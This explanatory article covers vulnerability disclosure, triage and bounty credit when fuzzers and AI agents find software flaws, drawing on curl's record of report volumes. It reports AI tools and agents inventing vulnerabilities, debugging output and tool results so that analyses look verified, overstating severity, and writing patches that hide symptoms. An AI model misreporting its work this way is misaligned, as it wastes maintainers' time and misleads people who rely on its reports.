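# Credit and priority when automated tools find software flaws without understanding them

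## How is a software flaw reported, checked and credited?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading private files or taking over a computer. An ordinary bug only makes a program misbehave. Outsiders find many of the vulnerabilities in widely used software, and most report them through a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the people responsible for the software, who prepare a fix, and the public learns of the flaw once users can protect themselves by updating. The finder normally gets public credit and sometimes money.

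Automated tools now find many software flaws. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and records which ones make it fail. AI agents, which are language models that can read code and run programs on their own, also search for flaws. Either kind of tool can show that a program fails before anyone knows why it fails, whether an attacker could exploit the failure, or how to fix it. Credit and payment, though, mostly go to whoever reports a flaw first.

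### One flaw from discovery to published fix

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) that decodes pictures and is included in several browsers. The library calculates the memory needed for one row of a picture by reading the width from the file and multiplying it by four, because each pixel takes four bytes. It stores the result in a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295. If a file declares a width of 1,073,741,825 pixels, each row needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the library calculates 4. It reserves four bytes, starts copying pixels into them, and continues into the adjacent memory.

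A researcher leaves a fuzzer running on the library overnight and the next morning finds one crash in the log, along with the file that caused it. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the American coordination centre CERT/CC, calls this researcher the finder. Whoever notifies the vendor is the reporter, usually the same person. The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the software, here two volunteers with day jobs. Deployers install the fix. A coordinator may step in when, for example, a flaw affects many vendors or a reporter and a vendor disagree.

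The finder sends the report privately, because an attacker who read it could exploit the flaw before a fix existed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, take such reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform that passes reports from researchers to software makers. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, take them by e-mail. The kernel's *Security bugs* page requires the exact version affected, a description, the conditions that cause the problem, and a reproducer, which is the input or script that lets someone else trigger the failure, such as the crashing picture. The kernel developers reason that a failure nobody can reproduce is not a security bug, because nobody can exploit it. They would also like a suspected location and a tested fix, but do not require them.

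The next step is triage, which means checking incoming reports to decide which are real, new and serious. Companies pay people to do this, sometimes in two layers. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, says in its *HackerOne Process* that HackerOne's staff validate a report first. GitLab's security team then reviews their work, closes duplicates (reports of flaws that somebody else has already reported) and scores the severity. Small open-source projects have no such staff. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, assumes that the maintainers of a project with one to five maintainers may be its whole response team.

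The two volunteers open the picture, watch their library crash, and search their records for an earlier report. Then they look for the root cause, the mistake in the code or design that causes the failure, and find the multiplication. They also have to judge the security impact, which a crash alone does not settle. The curl maintainers will probably not treat a crash as a vulnerability if it can lead to nothing worse, because a malicious server can already disrupt the program in simpler ways, for instance by stalling. Most of what reaches the Linux kernel security team turns out to be ordinary bugs mislabelled as security bugs. The flaw in the picture library is more serious. The attacker controls how far the library writes past its four bytes and what it writes there, and with some skill could use that to run their own code on the computer of anyone who opens the picture.

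The volunteers keep the flaw secret while they work on a fix, a period called the embargo. Projects set different lengths for it and count from different points. The curl project warns the makers of Linux distributions no more than seven days before a release. The Linux kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare a large rollout. Fewer people can examine a private fix, and OpenSSF warns that such a fix may fail to solve the problem or may break something else. Partly for this reason, many flaws get no embargo. The curl project handles flaws of low or medium severity in public. The Linux kernel developers ask anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public from the start, because in their experience several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

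One volunteer writes the patch, a change that makes the library refuse any width whose product will not fit, and the researcher confirms that it works. The flaw also needs a name that everyone can use, which is its number in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list of known vulnerabilities. Software makers, research groups, bounty platforms and other organisations may issue these numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign one to the organisation whose remit best fits the product, often its maker. Under the same rules, the two overflows in the example count as one vulnerability and get one number, because the memory overflows only as a result of the multiplication overflowing.

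On release day, the volunteers publish the new version with an advisory, a short notice that explains the flaw and thanks the researcher by name. Browser makers then include the fix in their own updates to users.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting valid vulnerabilities. The volunteers have no such programme, and neither does curl, but a browser maker might pay. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays under its *Security Bug Bounty Program* for flaws in other people's libraries if its own products include those libraries. On Bugcrowd, another commercial platform, the company that runs a programme sets the amount, typically according to the flaw's priority rating and its effect on the business. According to Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, payment comes when a report's status changes from "Triaged" to "Unresolved", meaning that the company has accepted the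 flaw but still has to fix it. In the invented case, the researcher collects the bounty, and the two people who diagnosed and repaired the library get nothing.

### Five steps from a crash to a fix

The story contains five separate achievements, and different people can be responsible for each.

| Step | In the example | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone observes the failure | The fuzzer logs a crash | The finder, or the finder's tool |
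| 2. Others can reproduce it | The same picture crashes the library on the maintainers' computers | The reporter supplies the reproducer and the triager runs it |
| 3. Someone knows the root cause | The product of width and four does not fit into 32 bits | A maintainer or a company's security engineer, sometimes the reporter |
| 4. Someone knows the security impact | A crafted picture can overwrite memory and perhaps run the attacker's code | The triager or maintainer, sometimes the reporter |
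| 5. A fix exists | The library refuses such widths | A maintainer or developer, sometimes the reporter |

A raw finding is a report that stops at the first or second step. It contains what a tool produced, such as a crash or a suspected flaw, and leaves someone else to work out the cause, the impact and the fix. It may be entirely true, unlike slop, which is a machine-written report that is wrong or invented and for which not even the first step was done.

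A large company can divide these steps among several employees. In the CVE Program's *CVE DQAF Role Inventory*, one person finds the flaw, a coordinator manages the report, a security engineer reproduces it and confirms the root cause, a developer writes the fix, and another person may write the catalogue entry. In the picture library, the same two volunteers do everything after the second step.

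The steps need not come in order. The Linux kernel developers welcome a proposed fix even if it proves wrong, because it helps them understand the bug. Institutions also differ in which steps they ask for before they act. The catalogue depends on the fourth step. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, but a flaw should get its number whether or not a fix is available. Since August 2026, the issuing organisation may publish an entry without the flaw's type or cause if it cannot yet determine that information, provided it adds the type later.

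Bounty programmes require less of the reporter. Bugcrowd counts a report as valid if the vulnerability is within the programme's scope and the triager or the programme's owner can reproduce it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) made a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment for Firefox flaws. Somebody must still establish that the failure is a security problem, and how serious it is, before anyone can set the payment, but the programme's own staff can do this. A reporter who has reached only the second step may therefore have done enough to earn the bounty.

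### The first valid report takes the bounty

When two people report the same flaw, most programmes pay only one of them. Bugcrowd requires a researcher to be the first to report the vulnerability, and it excludes problems already on the company's own list of known issues. Consensys, a blockchain software company, uses common wording in its *Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for the first report received "provided that it can be fully reproduced". A vague early report therefore does not take priority over a usable later one. Consensys also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities that stem from one underlying issue. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, each programme decides whether the second reporter can read the original report or is given only its number.

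Only the first report earns the bounty because the company is paying to learn of something it did not know, and by the time the second report arrives, it knows. Mozilla says, roughly, that it wants to reward reports of problems it could not have detected or fixed without them, or reports that help a great deal with the fixing.

Fraud is the other consideration. If every reporter collected the full sum, a finder could pass the flaw to nine friends and multiply the payout by ten, and triagers would have to work out which of the ten had really found it alone. Dividing a fixed sum among all reporters caps the cost, but the finder's friends can still reduce an honest rival's share, and the company cannot settle the shares until it knows that no more duplicates will come. A rule based on time of arrival avoids these problems, and the platform already records the date and hour of each report.

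Some programmes soften the "first reporter wins" rule. Mozilla applied it strictly until 2020. Mozilla's *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) explains that it dropped the rule partly because people who fuzzed the daily test versions of Firefox could lose a bounty by a few hours. At first, Mozilla split the bounty among everyone who reported the flaw within 72 hours of the first report. The window is now 48 hours, and Mozilla pays extra for the better report if the two differ in quality.

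Elsewhere, a small difference in timing can decide priority, the claim to have been first. Google's bounty staff recall in *Duplicates* that one researcher lost by seconds. They recommend reporting every bug as early as possible, even before anyone can exploit it, and adding the rest later. This advice is sensible for the individual, who secures priority at an early step and can still earn a bonus for the later ones. But a reporter who first spends a week on the cause and the impact risks losing priority to someone who reports sooner.

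### What reporters gain besides money

Many people who report flaws are never paid a bounty. Public credit still has some value to those who look for flaws for a living. OpenSSF says reporters may reasonably ask for a CVE number, an acknowledgment in the release notes, and the chance to publish their own advisory on the day the fix comes out.

The CVE catalogue's rules keep credit out of the description of a flaw and leave it to an optional field, which distinguishes more roles than most acknowledgements do. An entry can separately name the finder, the reporter, the analyst who checked the flaw's accuracy or severity, the developer who prepared the remedy, and the tool. An entry for the picture library could credit the fuzzer with the discovery, the researcher with the report, and the volunteers with the analysis and the repair, but nobody is required to fill in the field that way. The Linux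 kernel has a simpler custom, a line in the published fix that names who reported the bug. Reporters who also supply the fix sign it as its authors and get credit for both.

Platforms also score researchers and rank them on public leaderboards. On Bugcrowd, the first report of a critical flaw earns 40 points and a duplicate earns 10. For a moderate flaw, the first report earns 10 points and a duplicate earns none. In HackerOne's *Reputation* system, a researcher starts with 100 points, gains 7 for a report that passes triage and 2 for most duplicates, and loses 5 for a report that does not apply and 10 for spam. A large bounty can add up to 50 more. A high score makes a researcher eligible for invitations to private programmes, while a falling score limits how many reports they may send. Reporting a flaw first therefore brings both money and access to later work. Neither platform's points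 table has an entry for explaining a root cause or writing a fix.

That omission matters less when the person who finds a flaw has also studied it. The Linux kernel developers observe that reporters who have analysed the cause of a bug almost always have an accurate idea of how to fix it, because they have spent a long time on it. A reward for such a report also pays for that understanding, even if no one prices it separately. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) point out in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that disclosure has relied on human time and abilities for 25 years, and that the new tools arrived before anyone had updated the process.

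A researcher who finds a crash with a fuzzer may not have studied it at all. Suppose the report contains only an image file and the sentence "This file crashes your library." The report is true, the maintainers can reproduce the crash, and no one has reported it before. What credit is the first reporter owed when a tool found the flaw and no one has done the later steps?

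## What does a tool know when it finds a flaw?

How much credit the first reporter deserves depends partly on how much the tool has worked out. A fuzzer and an AI agent could both accurately report the flaw in the picture library, but the fuzzer would leave nearly all of the diagnosis to the two volunteers. The agent might give them a diagnosis and a patch, which they would have to check.

### How a fuzzer finds a crash

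Before fuzzing can start, somebody writes a fuzz target, also known as a harness. This is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test, here the picture decoder. The fuzzer also gets a collection of starting inputs, such as a few small pictures. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, describes the loop that follows:

1. The fuzzer takes an input from the collection and changes it at random, for example by altering a byte, erasing a few, or splicing two inputs together.
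2. It runs the target on the changed input and records which parts of the code run.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, so that later changes can build on it.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer writes the input to disk.

A fuzzer that keeps the inputs that reach new code is called "coverage-guided", and it needs far fewer guesses than a blind one. The manual includes a toy program that crashes only if its input begins with the characters "HI!", which it checks one at a time. Blind guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the H first, because an input that starts with H reaches new code, and then build on that input to find the I. It also tracks which values the program compares, which helps. In the manual's sample run, the last progress line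 before the crash comes at try 1,832.

The fuzzer did this without information about what "HI!" means or what the program is for. It needed only a signal when an input reached new code and another when the program failed.

People used to supply the rest of the knowledge by writing the targets, but AI models now write many of them. Google (2024) reported that AI-written targets had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and the existing targets could not reach it. Another was in a function that already had a human-written target, because running a line of code once does not show that it works for every input. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a more recent project that generated 472 targets for 58 libraries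 connected with the Chrome browser in two weeks. The team filed 30 vulnerabilities, and the libraries' developers had confirmed 16 of them by the time the team wrote up the work.

### What a sanitizer adds to the record

A fuzzer detects a failure if the program crashes or hangs, but many memory errors cause neither. If the crafted picture contains only a few pixels, the library might write a dozen bytes past the four it reserved, corrupt whatever is stored there, and keep running, so the fuzzer would save nothing.

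A sanitizer, which is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a test copy of the program, makes such errors visible. *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explains the most common one. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, AddressSanitizer keeps one "shadow" byte that records how many of the eight the program may use. A 0 means all of them, a 4 means only the first four, and certain other values mean none. It also places forbidden gaps between separate pieces of memory. Before each read or write, the program looks up the shadow byte and stops with an error report if the access is not allowed.

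In the picture library, the four reserved bytes would have a shadow value of 4. The first four bytes of pixels pass the check. The fifth fails, and the program stops before it silently damages anything. A program typically takes about twice as long to run with these checks, according to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*.

The researcher would find the following in the morning's log, alongside the crashing picture:

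- the type of error, here an overflow of a reserved block of memory
- whether the program was reading or writing, and how many bytes
- the line of source code that made the faulty access, and the chain of function calls that led to it
- the position of the access, immediately after a block of four bytes
- the line that reserved the block.

An AddressSanitizer report is strong evidence that something is wrong. The tool gives no false alarms if developers use it properly, which includes building the whole program with it. The report is also a good place to start looking for the cause.

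The record does not contain the cause, though. It lists the line that copies the pixels, and that line is correct. The mistake is in the earlier multiplication, which AddressSanitizer did not flag because it checks memory accesses, not arithmetic. Somebody still has to work out why the library reserved four bytes for a row of a billion pixels. Even the error type is a best guess. Trail of Bits warns that the sanitizer only compares values in shadow memory, so it can report a real error under a misleading name.

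Finding a crash doesn't reveal its security impact either. According to the guide to AFL, another well-known fuzzer, judging whether an attacker could exploit a crash can take a lot of debugging and code analysis. To help with this, AFL has a mode that keeps changing the crashing input in ways that still crash the program, so that a person can see how much control an attacker would have over the faulty address.

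A clean run is only weak evidence that a program is correct. If a wrong calculation sends the program to another block of memory that it is allowed to use, the sanitizer doesn't detect the error. Developers can widen the definition of failure, for instance by making an image library stop whenever it decodes the same picture twice with different results, but someone has to think of each rule first.

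### How an AI agent tests a suspicion

An agent can instead start with a suspected cause. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic model and described it as strikingly capable at computer security. A summary of the work, *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), describes a simple set-up. The team put the target program in an isolated environment and asked the model, more or less, to find a security vulnerability in it. They ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and had each agent concentrate on a different file. Each agent read the code, formed a hypothesis, ran the program to test it, and wrote a report with a reproducer. A final agent checked the reports.

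An agent might read the picture library's multiplication, notice that nothing limits the width, and write a script that creates a picture 1,073,741,825 pixels wide. It would then build the library with a sanitizer and open the picture. The library might reject the file because of an unrelated formatting error. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes the same Anthropic model responding to such a setback by reading the failure, adjusting its hypothesis and trying again. The proof is the program's predicted behavior, if it eventually occurs.

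Running the program makes a tool much better at telling whether a flaw can be exploited. A developer who audits WordPress plugins with AI writes on anchor.host that models are very good at spotting code that looks exploitable, but much worse at judging whether an attack would get past WordPress's own defences. This weakness caused most of the developer's rejected reports. The developer's remedy was to make the model install the plugin on a real WordPress site and try the attack.

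An agent's report offers two kinds of evidence, a reproducer and an explanation. Anyone can rerun the reproducer and see the same crash. The explanation is text that the model generated, and it can be wrong even if the crash is real.

### Which of the five steps can agents complete?

It is fair to say that a fuzzer finds flaws without understanding them. How much an agent understands differs from step to step, and the answer has changed quickly.

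In August 2025, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* described an experiment in which an AI tool produced plenty of false alarms. It also triggered real problems many times without recognising them. An AI system from the company AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, according to a company post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

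Agents can also make their findings reproducible. *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), by the security company Netskope, describes an agent that chose where to look in the company's own software and had to prove each bug on a real system. A second copy of the agent then had to verify the proof on clean machines. The clean machines matter because agents sometimes misread their own tests. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that misinterpret or invent the output of a compiler or an analysis tool, so that an analysis looks verified when it is not. Their survey relies mostly on older studies and does not establish how often current agents do this.

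Repeated checking has not removed the work for people either. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes running four different sequences of agents, with two models, over hundreds of code repositories. Some sequences included several rounds of revalidation, but the security team still accepted that it would get duplicates, perhaps more false alarms, and more triage work.

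Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that the service now passes the crashes it finds to an AI agent, CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system tests that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still works. Google's engineers review each patch before it goes out, at least during the trial phase.

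Passing those tests is good evidence that a patch works, but weaker evidence that the agent has found the cause. A bad patch for the picture library could refuse only pictures exactly 1,073,741,825 pixels wide. The crash would disappear and every ordinary picture would still open, but a picture one pixel wider would still overflow the calculation. The studies that Ding and colleagues review contain many patches like this, which remove the symptom without fixing the underlying mistake.

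Security impact involves two skills, and agents are much better at one of them. They can now often show what an attacker could do with a flaw. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test on 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Given five attempts at each, Claude Mythos Preview turned a known crash into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choosing in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model can combine several flaws into a complete attack. An earlier Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, seems to have identified the same bugs as Mythos in one test without being able to exploit them, according to *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities*.

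Judging how serious a flaw is for real users is harder. Help Net Security reports that Mythos gave the wrong severity to 14 of the 27 findings that people had checked, and overstated it in 13 of those. Severity depends on how people install the software, what privileges it has, and what an attacker needs beforehand. Source code rarely contains that information. The developers of SQLite, a small database that many other programs include, say that every past vulnerability in it requires an attacker who can either run database commands or get the program to open a malicious database file. Few real applications allow either, so a real bug in SQLite may be harmless in most of the programs that contain it.

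### A reporter with no coding experience finds a real flaw

The person who submits a report may understand much less or much more than it contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how an expert, Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had up to four agents search WordPress for a particularly dangerous class of flaw for at least six hours. Kues knew which class to ask for, and he removed the code's version history so that the model could not use it to cheat.

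Greg Otto, a journalist at the security news site CyberScoop, had no such background. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) recounts listening to an OpenAI executive talk about the slop that was overwhelming open-source maintainers. Otto wondered whether a reporter could find flaws with AI if it was that easy.

One free model, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped Otto choose the target. He wanted to avoid both abandoned software, where a flaw would matter to nobody, and Linux, which thousands of experts already examine. The model suggested WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files. Otto chose WPIDE, a plugin with more than 40,000 active installations that lets a site's administrator edit files and run code from the browser.

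Otto then followed the model's instructions to install the plugin, open its folder in a code editor and search for a certain label. Otto did not know what the label meant and treated the unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map". The model also explained the basic concepts, including the token that WordPress uses to check where a request came from. Otto discovered, tested and submitted the flaw in six hours, using two free models.

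The flaw was real. The plugin's developers had tried to repair an earlier vulnerability, published in July 2026, but left a gap that let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into changing the site. *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026), a technical report that another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, helped write, gives the dates. Otto reported the flaw on 30 October through Patchstack, a company that handles vulnerability reports for WordPress plugins, and validation took 24 hours. On 8 November the developers released a repaired version and named Otto as the reporter in the release notes. Two days later Patchstack published the CVE entry, rating the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

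Although its reporter was a beginner, the published report goes beyond a raw finding. It explains why the earlier repair fell short and what an attacker could do as a result, and it describes tests that confirm both. It leaves only the fix to the plugin's developers. Otto had just learned the name of the central safeguard and could hardly have judged the explanation without help, but the tests did not depend on Otto's expertise.

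Otto concludes that for many classes of bugs the barrier to discovery has disappeared, and that thousands of people must be finding this out. One success doesn't show how many beginners try and fail. The July entry had already described the original weakness, which may have made the remaining gap easier to find. Still, the case shows that a person can now get a valid report, a CVE number and public credit without being able to read the code.

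### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

A few months earlier, in July 2026, several dozen CVE entries appeared that linked to advisories from a single new account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Many concerned SQLite. Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested six of the SQLite advisories, which had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8.

Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, compared each of six advisories with the source code of the SQLite version it named, then built that version with AddressSanitizer and ran the supplied reproducer unchanged. None of the six reproducers caused a crash. Three ran normally, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before they reached the supposed flaw. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that the developers added years after the named version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines.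 A third described a fix in a later version, but the developers had not changed the file in that version.

In a broader audit, JFrog found that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were completely made up. Berger's evidence that a machine wrote them is weaker because it includes the result of an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes, but the evidence that the advisories are false does not depend on that result.

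The invented flaws had nevertheless received CVE numbers, just as Otto's real one did. MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the catalogue, had issued the numbers for the invented flaws. SQLite's founder, Hipp, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the developers. Coopersmith explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that organisations that issue numbers for other people's software mostly rely on the honour system, because they often lack the money, software or details to check a claim. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, after the complaints. A CVE number therefore does not show that anyone has reproduced the flaw.

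Comparing the reports step by step shows how a raw finding differs from slop:

| Step | Fuzzer crash in the picture library | Otto's report on WPIDE | The six SQLite advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes the failure | Yes | Yes | No failure occurs |
| Others can reproduce it | Yes, with the saved picture | Yes | No |
| Root cause | Missing | Explained | Invented |
| Security impact | Missing | Explained | Invented |
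| Fix | Missing | Left to the developers | Invented in at least one case |

The fuzzer's report is true, although it is the least complete of these. The SQLite advisories look far more finished, with a cause and a severity score in each, but every row is false. A triager who judged by completeness would start with those advisories. Ding and colleagues point out that clear, well-organised writing used to be a useful sign of careful work, and that language models have weakened it. An ordinary false alarm from a rule-based scanner is easier to dismiss because it does not imitate expert reasoning.

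Running the reproducer is a much better test than reading the prose, but it does not check everything in the report. One of the account's 55 advisories described a real bug but included details that nobody had verified. A triager who confirmed the bug would still have had to check the affected versions and the severity.

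## What have open-source maintainers seen?

The fullest record comes from the curl project. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, has written about its security reports for years, and the team's policy is to publish every report, including the wrong ones, after dealing with it. In 2025 the team struggled mainly with reports of invented vulnerabilities. By the spring of 2026 most reports were accurate, but they arrived faster than the small team could comfortably work through them.

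### From a successful bounty to a flood of slop

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. It offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave in February 2026. About one report in six described a real vulnerability. By the time the programme closed, the project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000.

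Stenberg believes curl used to receive fewer reports because people had to work hard to find something worth reporting. Now anyone can ask a language model to find a vulnerability in curl and make it sound terrible, then send off the answer. In May 2025, someone claimed to have found a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. They included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function they blamed did not exist in curl. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on the report.

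Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The other three quarters included what he called human slop, bad reports that he often suspected, but could not be sure, were written by an AI.

Even a worthless report took three or four of curl's seven security team members between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and the team had received eight reports in the week before he wrote. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one invented flaw could use up all of that time.

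Other people were using AI to find real flaws in curl during the same months. Stenberg says the first accurate report that seemed to come from AI arrived on 11 August 2025, from the team behind Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Two researchers, Joshua Rogers and Stanislav Fort, then sent the maintainers long lists of suspected problems from AI-powered code analysers. By mid-October the maintainers had worked through 809 of these and fixed about 15%, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg explains the contrast by saying that a capable person with a good tool can do very good work, while someone who submits the tool's output unchecked gets "really stupid things".

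The project kept receiving slop despite the useful lists. In his slides for the February talk, Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30 to 70% of submissions, but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. He told the audience that only one report in 20 or 30 was now real. The project had stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

### The reports came back without the money

When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The team soon regretted the move, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the inflow of reports had fallen substantially, and wondered whether returning to HackerOne would increase it again.

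In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all written with AI help, and said slop was no longer a problem. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that 18 reports arrived within 24 hours one Thursday in May. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive.

Stenberg's posts and talks give the following picture. Most of the figures are his own estimates.

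| Period | Reports arriving | Slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About two a week | No estimate | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 20% | About 5% |
| Winter of 2025–26 | Nine in the last week of December | 30–70% | One in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | Almost none | 15–16% |

It is unclear what got rid of the slop, because the rewards ended, the reporting channel changed twice and the models improved, all within a few months. Money can't fully explain the volume of reports, since they reached a record rate with no bounty on offer. At Stenberg's February talk, an audience member described a project that had never paid for reports but had seen them increase by 600%.

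The new reports have also revealed many vulnerabilities. By mid-November 2026, according to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

### Most of the findings are real bugs

However, the confirmed share had only returned to its 2024 level. The share of reports that describe a real problem with no security impact, which Stenberg calls "just a bug", had grown. It was about 43% for most of 2026.

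In May 2026 the curl team received its first scan by Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model discussed earlier. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing, though he added that AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than any earlier code analyser. This was one scan of one heavily examined program, so it is weak evidence about what the model can do on other software.

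A larger batch came on 5 November, after the project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software. The first e-mail announced 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were just bugs
- 3 were not bugs at all
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

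The batch was excellent as a bug report, since 41 of the 45 findings led to something worth fixing. But only five findings qualified as vulnerabilities, partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

Stenberg also finds that most of the bugs AI discovers are ones no user has ever run into. Curl has hundreds of options, and a model can keep trying unusual combinations until one does something odd. A person normally reports a bug because it interfered with what they were doing, which shows that it affects at least one user.

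### Why can a good report cost more time than a bad one?

A maintainer can close a slop report once it is clear that the function it cites doesn't exist or that its reproducer does nothing. An accurate report can't be closed so early. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists what Stenberg does with each one: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, understand the vulnerability, write a detailed advisory, and discuss the work with the reporter and his team. Of the five steps from crash to fix, today's reports usually arrive with the first two done and the third attempted. The maintainers still have to judge the security impact and complete the fix.

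According to the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk from October, each issue takes hours to days. Most of that time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether the problem is a vulnerability. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the repair is usually quick. The reports rarely contain fixes, according to the same slides. A month later, many of the OSS-Scanner findings did come with patches, and a few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix.

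Reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat the same points, which makes this worse. Stenberg asks reporters to begin by describing the problem and the harm it does in a few sentences of their own. He says anyone who cannot do this does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

A borderline finding can take up maintainers' time long after the fix. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. Such addresses cannot exist in the internet's normal naming system, so an attack would have needed several unlikely conditions. The maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December and decided that it did not deserve a CVE number. In February the reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the project for its reasons that month and again in May and June, and got much the same answer each time. MITRE sided with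 the project on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

The maintainers don't think they can ignore minor vulnerabilities, because reporters can appeal. If the maintainers refuse a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else will assign one. They are also reluctant to hand out numbers freely, because curl runs in an estimated thirty billion installations and every new CVE sends security teams around the world to check and update their copies.

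Serious flaws can be much easier to judge. On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg called it "awesome". The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third curl vulnerability since 2021 to get that rating. A good report saves work when the danger is clear, but the team spends far more of its time on accurate reports of problems that may not matter.

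### Maintainers take a month off

By May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. He typically worked about 50 hours a week on curl, but he was now working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could in theory ignore the reports but felt responsible for software they had helped put into devices everywhere. A growing list of possible vulnerabilities that nobody had looked at was a strain in itself.

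The maintainers therefore refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days they felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. They had expected a backlog to arrive all at once when they reopened in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, about one a day, which was no more than before the break. It is unclear why the July reports didn't all arrive then. Some finders may have lost interest, and others may have waited.

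The pressure returned in the autumn, and the project changed its rules again. Since 26 October 2026, reporters must file anything they consider low or medium severity as a public GitHub issue. HackerOne is now only for flaws that may be high or critical, though reporters who are unsure may still ask there first. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most reports are now public from the start.

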